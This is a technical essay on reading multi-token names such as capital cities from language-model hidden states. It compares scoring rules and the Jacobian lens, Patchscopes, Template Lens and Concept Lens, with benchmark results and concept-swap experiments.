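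$$\log p(\text{name}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(t_j\mid\text{prompt},t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})$$

In this example with invented numbers, we prompt a model for the capital of Trinidad and Tobago. "Port" has a probability of 0.30 as the first token, and "Kingston", the capital of Jamaica, has 0.20. After "Port", "of" has a probability of 0.50 and a hyphen 0.40. After "Port of", "Spain" has 0.90. After "Port-", "of" has 0.85 and "au" 0.10. The last two tokens of "Port-of-Spain" and "Port-au-Prince", a second hyphen and then "Spain" or "Prince", have 0.99 each.

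| Candidate | Tokens | Probability | Sum of logs | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingston | 1 | 0.200 | -1.61 | -1.61 |
| Port of Spain | 3 | 0.135 | -2.00 | -0.67 |
| Port-of-Spain | 5 | 0.100 | -2.30 | -0.46 |
| Port-au-Prince | 5 | 0.012 | -4.44 | -0.89 |

First-token scoring counts the answer as correct because "Port" is the most likely first token. Exact match does too, because picking the most likely token at each step produces "Port of Spain". But summing the log probabilities ranks Kingston first. Each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a longer name tends to score lower, and here the right answer's probability is also split between two spellings.

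Dividing the score by the number of tokens is the usual remedy, but it overcorrects. Port-au-Prince then scores higher than Kingston, although the model would write Kingston about seventeen times as often. The last two tokens of Port-au-Prince are almost certain once "Port-au" is in the text, so they raise its average without being evidence about Trinidad.

Two changes work better. One is to add the probabilities of all accepted spellings before taking the logarithm. The correct answer then has 0.235 and beats Kingston. The other is to compare a name only with itself, by asking how much more likely it is for this country than for the average country:

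$$\log p(\text{name}\mid\text{country})-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log p(\text{name}\mid\text{country}_k)$$

The same tokens appear on both sides, so most of the effect of length cancels. What remains depends on how countries and capitals are paired.

Neither change addresses a problem specific to offsets and linear maps, which predict only the state from which the model would write the first token. To get the second, one has to add "Port" to the text and let the model continue. The model can then use "Mauritius" in the prompt to produce "Louis" without using the offset or map. Morand and colleagues' Entity Lens avoids this problem because it generates the full name from the predicted vector, with no other text in the context.

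Hernandez and colleagues' editing test has a similar weakness. They edited the state for Chris Martin, the singer of Coldplay, so that GPT-J would name a different band, and the model wrote "Foo Fighters" and continued fluently. But once the model has written "Foo", "Fighters" is almost certain to follow. Changing Port Louis into Port Moresby, which share their first word, would be a much better test of whether an edit carries the whole name.

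### How much first-token scoring has distorted published results

Hernandez and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer, both when measuring faithfulness and when evaluating their edits. They acknowledge in an appendix that this can produce false positives. They also counted how many different first tokens the answers to each relation have. The figures below are for GPT-J's tokenizer.

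| Relation | Different answers | Different first tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Person to university | 69 | 37 |
| Person to father | 968 | 400 |
| Person to mother | 962 | 380 |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 208 |

Most relations are less affected. In 26 of the 47, every answer has its own first token under all three models' tokenizers, and the average share of such answers across all relations is about 93%. LLaMA-13B had an additional problem with years. Its tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so every president's birth year in the data begins with the token "1", and Hernandez and colleagues left the year relations out for that model.

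No two of their 24 capitals share a first token, so shared first tokens didn't inflate the faithfulness of 0.88. But this also means the list can contain at most one of the five "Port" capitals, so we can't learn from this result whether a linear map could separate them.

A name can't be right if its first token is wrong, so scoring whole names could only lower these figures. The figure for fathers could not fall far, since faithfulness was only 0.07 even with the shared tokens. The figure for universities is more worrying because GPT-J's map reached 0.64, which could fall much further.

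Rohweder and colleagues examined such a score in OLMo-3-7B. The model's top answer was the token "University" for 54 of the 91 people, so a map that produced "University" for everyone would agree with the model 59% of the time. The relation was also about 26 percentage points more faithful than their type-specific Jacobian lens predicted, which is consistent with the map defaulting to a common answer. They point out that the experiment in effect studies a different relation, in which each answer is only the first token of the original.

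#### When the subject is the wrong one

Rohweder and colleagues also found errors that come from the subject's name. An obscure name can compete with a better-known one that ends the same way. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the lens ranked a fragment of "whistleblower" first, probably because of a Norwegian law firm called Thommessen. For the actor Barry Sobel, its top five included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which suit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the results related to computer-controlled machining, which is abbreviated CNC.

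Rohweder and colleagues interpreted these examples by hand and did not count how often the confusion occurs. The examples suggest that the last few tokens of a name can dominate its representation. Among countries, the obvious risk is that Papua New Guinea's state resembles Guinea's. A map that then gave Conakry would have applied the relation correctly to the wrong country, but its answer would be scored as a failure of the relation under any of the rules above. Rohweder and colleagues recommend scoring complete answers and checking separately which entity the model associates with each name.

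### The Jacobian lens

Scoring rules apply to a model's output, but a relation may already be present in a middle layer. The logit lens reads middle layers as if they used the same directions as the last layer, but they often don't. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced a correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

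Like an LRE, the J-lens uses Jacobians, but from varied text instead of prompts about one relation, and it adds no constant. Here the Jacobian links the state $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, to the final state at position $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions, over all later positions, and over a thousand varied prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]\quad(t'\ge t),\qquad \text{scores}=U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

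Here $U$ is the unembedding. With $J_\ell$ equal to the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

On Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens and the logit lens agreed in the last several layers, and the J-lens also gave readable results at earlier layers where the logit lens didn't. In one example, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to work out 3² - 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The J-lens showed "nine" and later "seven", although neither word appeared in the output.

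They also tested whether the directions affect the model's output. They asked the model to think of a member of a category, such as a sport or a country, and then swapped that item's J-lens vector for another item's. The new item entered the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials.

The J-lens readout was mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and combinations of a few J-lens vectors never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of the hidden states. A capital missing from the readout may therefore still be in the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that each J-lens vector belongs to a single token. Because the lens includes effects on later positions, it could show both "Port" and "Louis", but as separate entries. Adding their vectors would lose the order of the tokens, as averaging embedding rows does.

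### Existing ways to read longer names

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, compare three earlier approaches and propose a fourth.

**Patchscopes**, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, inserts a hidden state into a new prompt and has the model describe it. The answer can have any length, and the method needs little preparation. However, Gong and colleagues cite *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026), which found that the describing model's familiar word associations can override what the inserted state contains. A state that encodes only "Port" could come out as "Port Louis" because "Louis" is a familiar continuation.

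Template Lens, one of Gurnee and colleagues' extensions of the J-lens, can find only names on a fixed list. For each name, Gong and colleagues' version averages the model's states at the end of 200 sentence openings that lead naturally to that name. It then subtracts the average over all names and adjusts for the directions in which the states vary most.

Oracle Lens, also from Gurnee and colleagues, trains additional models to describe a state in words and to reconstruct a state from words. It needs no list, but Gong and colleagues estimate that preparing it for one layer takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours on an A100 data-centre graphics processor.

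### Concept Lens

The fourth approach, Concept Lens, uses the J-lens to suggest how a name begins and then checks complete names against the hidden state. It has four steps:

1. Apply the J-lens to the state and take tokens from several parts of the ranking as possible first tokens.
2. Give the model the original text and one of these tokens, ask which concept it will think of, and keep the likeliest completions. "Port" might lead to Port Louis and Port Moresby.
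3. Put each candidate into a carrier prompt, which asks the model to remember the concept and then continues with a fixed, unrelated sentence. Derive the candidate's vector from the hidden states in that sentence.
4. Convert the vector to the layer under study and rank all candidates, together with the whole vocabulary, by how well their directions match the state.

In step 3, Gong and colleagues subtract the usual state $\mu_t$ at each position of the fixed sentence, and combine what is left with weights $\alpha_t$ that add up to 1:

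$$v_C=\sum_t\alpha_t\left(h_t(C)-\mu_t\right)$$

They chose the weights on 300 single-token words, for which the J-lens supplies a reference direction. If the carrier layer differs from the layer under study, they look for a vector at the layer under study that has the same effect through the J-lens. Apart from a final normalisation, the ranking in step 4 then depends on $\cos(J_\ell v_C,\,J_\ell h_\ell)$. Each candidate has one vector, whose length doesn't affect the cosine, so a five-token name has no built-in disadvantage.

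The fixed sentence in the carrier prompt is "The capital of France is Paris." Subtracting the average should remove most of its effect, but a study of capitals should use a different sentence.

#### How well it finds names

Gong and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 incomplete sentences that require an intermediate step to complete. In one, the model has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", it should first identify the object as a black hole, a term that isn't in the sentence. They counted a readout as successful if the unnamed concept ranked in the top ten at any layer in a wide middle band.

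They used five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.3-70B, and two versions of the method. One used the J-lens and the other the R-lens, a variant that Blank, Bhatia and Nanda published in August 2026 to improve results in the early layers.

| Method | Top ten, average of five models | Top ten when the target is supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 36.6% | 80.2% to 98.8% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 54.5% | 81.8% to 95.9% |
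| Template Lens | 21.7% | 67.5% to 80.8% |

Taking the best of up to 52 layers makes success easier, but it doesn't explain the results, since random rankings succeeded in less than 0.1% of cases. Template Lens did badly mainly because its list of 38,400 names contained only 25.7% of the targets.

The last column shows that the main problem is proposing candidates. Concept Lens usually ranked the right name high when it was available, but with the J-lens, the candidates included the right name for only 30% to 56% of the sentences. The hard part is mostly finding the first token, since the model completed the name correctly in 89.9% of cases when given the right first token and the sentence.

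This comparison makes ranking look somewhat easier than it is. When the target is supplied, the right name competes with the vocabulary and the few names the model proposed, rather than with the vocabulary and 38,400 names as under Template Lens. A better proposer would also add more wrong names that score close to the right one.

The results also depend on wording. When Gong and colleagues rephrased 1,518 of the sentences as questions or instructions, success with the J-lens stayed between 31% and 56% for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, but was at most 4.2% for Qwen3-14B. They suggest that Qwen may not form the intermediate concept under those prompts, but the lens may instead be failing to detect it. It's hard to tell which without an independent way to know what the state contains.

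#### Does the vector stand for the whole name?

A more controlled experiment used 500 words that are single tokens in all five models. Gong and colleagues split each word into two tokens, such as "air" and "port", derived a vector from the split form, and looked for the closest of the 500 original J-lens directions. The closest direction was that of the right word in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, compared with at most 66.8% when they used the first fragment's direction or the average of both fragments.

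As in Busigin and Pinter's experiments, the test needs words that have a single-token form, so it leaves out names like Port Louis.

The best evidence on the "Port" problem is a smaller test of 37 pairs of concepts that share a first token, so that token alone cannot separate any of them. Each pair came with one sentence for each concept, and counted as correct only if the right concept scored higher on both sentences. Concept Lens separated between 19 and 26 pairs, depending on the model. On the three smaller models it separated 22, 26 and 19, while averaging all the tokens' directions separated 18, 7 and 7. The vectors therefore contain information beyond the first token, but this test is much harder than the one with split words, and Concept Lens failed on roughly a third to a half of the pairs.

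#### The proposing model sees the prompt

In step 2, the model reads the original text, so it can often work out "black hole" from the description without using the hidden state. When Gong and colleagues removed the first-token clue and let the model propose concepts from the text alone, the method with the R-lens still succeeded in 41% to 55% of cases. On Qwen3.6-27B, it did better without the clue (52.8%) than with it (40.3%). A name's presence among the candidates is therefore no evidence that the hidden state contains it, and that evidence has to come from the ranking.

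To check the ranking, they replaced each hidden state with one from a paired sentence about a different concept, keeping the candidates and their vectors fixed. On Qwen3.6-27B, the share of targets in the top ten fell from 68.9% to 3.6%, and it fell similarly on the other four models. The ranking therefore depends on the state. But a state that merely reflects words such as "gravity" and "light" might also match the vector for "black hole", so the test doesn't show that the model had identified the concept.

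It also turned out that the model's own probabilities were nearly as good at ranking. On a fixed set of candidates, Gong and colleagues compared Concept Lens with the average log probability per token:

| Model | Concept Lens, top ten | Average log probability, top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.3% | 70.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 86.6% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.1% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88.2% | 84.4% |
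| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.0% | 88.1% |

For the last three models, Concept Lens's advantage is small enough that it could come from using the best result across layers, while the probability gave only one result. On Qwen3-14B, ranking by probability placed the right name first 32.7% of the time, against 20.1% for Concept Lens.

#### Swapping one concept for another

Interventions partly address this worry. Gong and colleagues took two sentences that prompt for the same property of different concepts, $C$ and $D$. While the model processed the first sentence, they removed the direction for $C$ from its hidden states at several layers and added the direction for $D$. If the vectors represent the concepts they are labeled with, the model's answer should change to the one for $D$. They set the strength of the added direction from the model's normal run on the second sentence, so they couldn't tune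 it to get good results.

The answer for $D$ entered the top ten in 27.6% to 60.9% of trials, and in 15.7% to 59.4% of trials the original answer also dropped out. Template Lens produced both changes in only 1.4% to 9.8% of trials, and adding random directions did so in at most 1.6%. Qwen3.6-27B had the lowest scores and Llama-3.3-70B the highest.

As with the capital vector in GPT-2 Medium, a successful swap doesn't show that the model normally works this way. The trials that only removed $C$ give more direct evidence. In those trials, the original answer stayed in the top ten only 30% to 43% of the time, compared with 90% to 97% in trials that added a random direction. This suggests that the direction for $C$ matters in a normal run. The control would have been stronger if Gong and colleagues had also removed other directions of similar size, such as those for unrelated concepts.

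### Reading capitals with these tools

About a tenth of the sentences in Gong and colleagues' benchmark are about places, but the paper doesn't report results for capitals. The method's main weakness doesn't apply to capitals, because the list of possible answers is short and known. A researcher can skip the first two steps, derive a vector for each of the 193 capitals from a carrier prompt, and rank them against the state. The candidates then no longer come from the model that reads the prompt. Template Lens also becomes a reasonable alternative, since its list would contain every target.

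The list should also include other large cities, as in the parallelogram test, and the five "Port" capitals need a separate score. If an offset or a linear map predicts a vector for Mauritius, that score should measure whether Port Louis ranks above the other four. A researcher would first need to check that predicted vectors and carrier vectors are comparable, for example by testing whether the model's real state at "Port Louis" matches the carrier vector for Port Louis. Gong and colleagues tested states that the model had produced itself, and a vector computed from an offset may lie in a region where the J-lens is less reliable.
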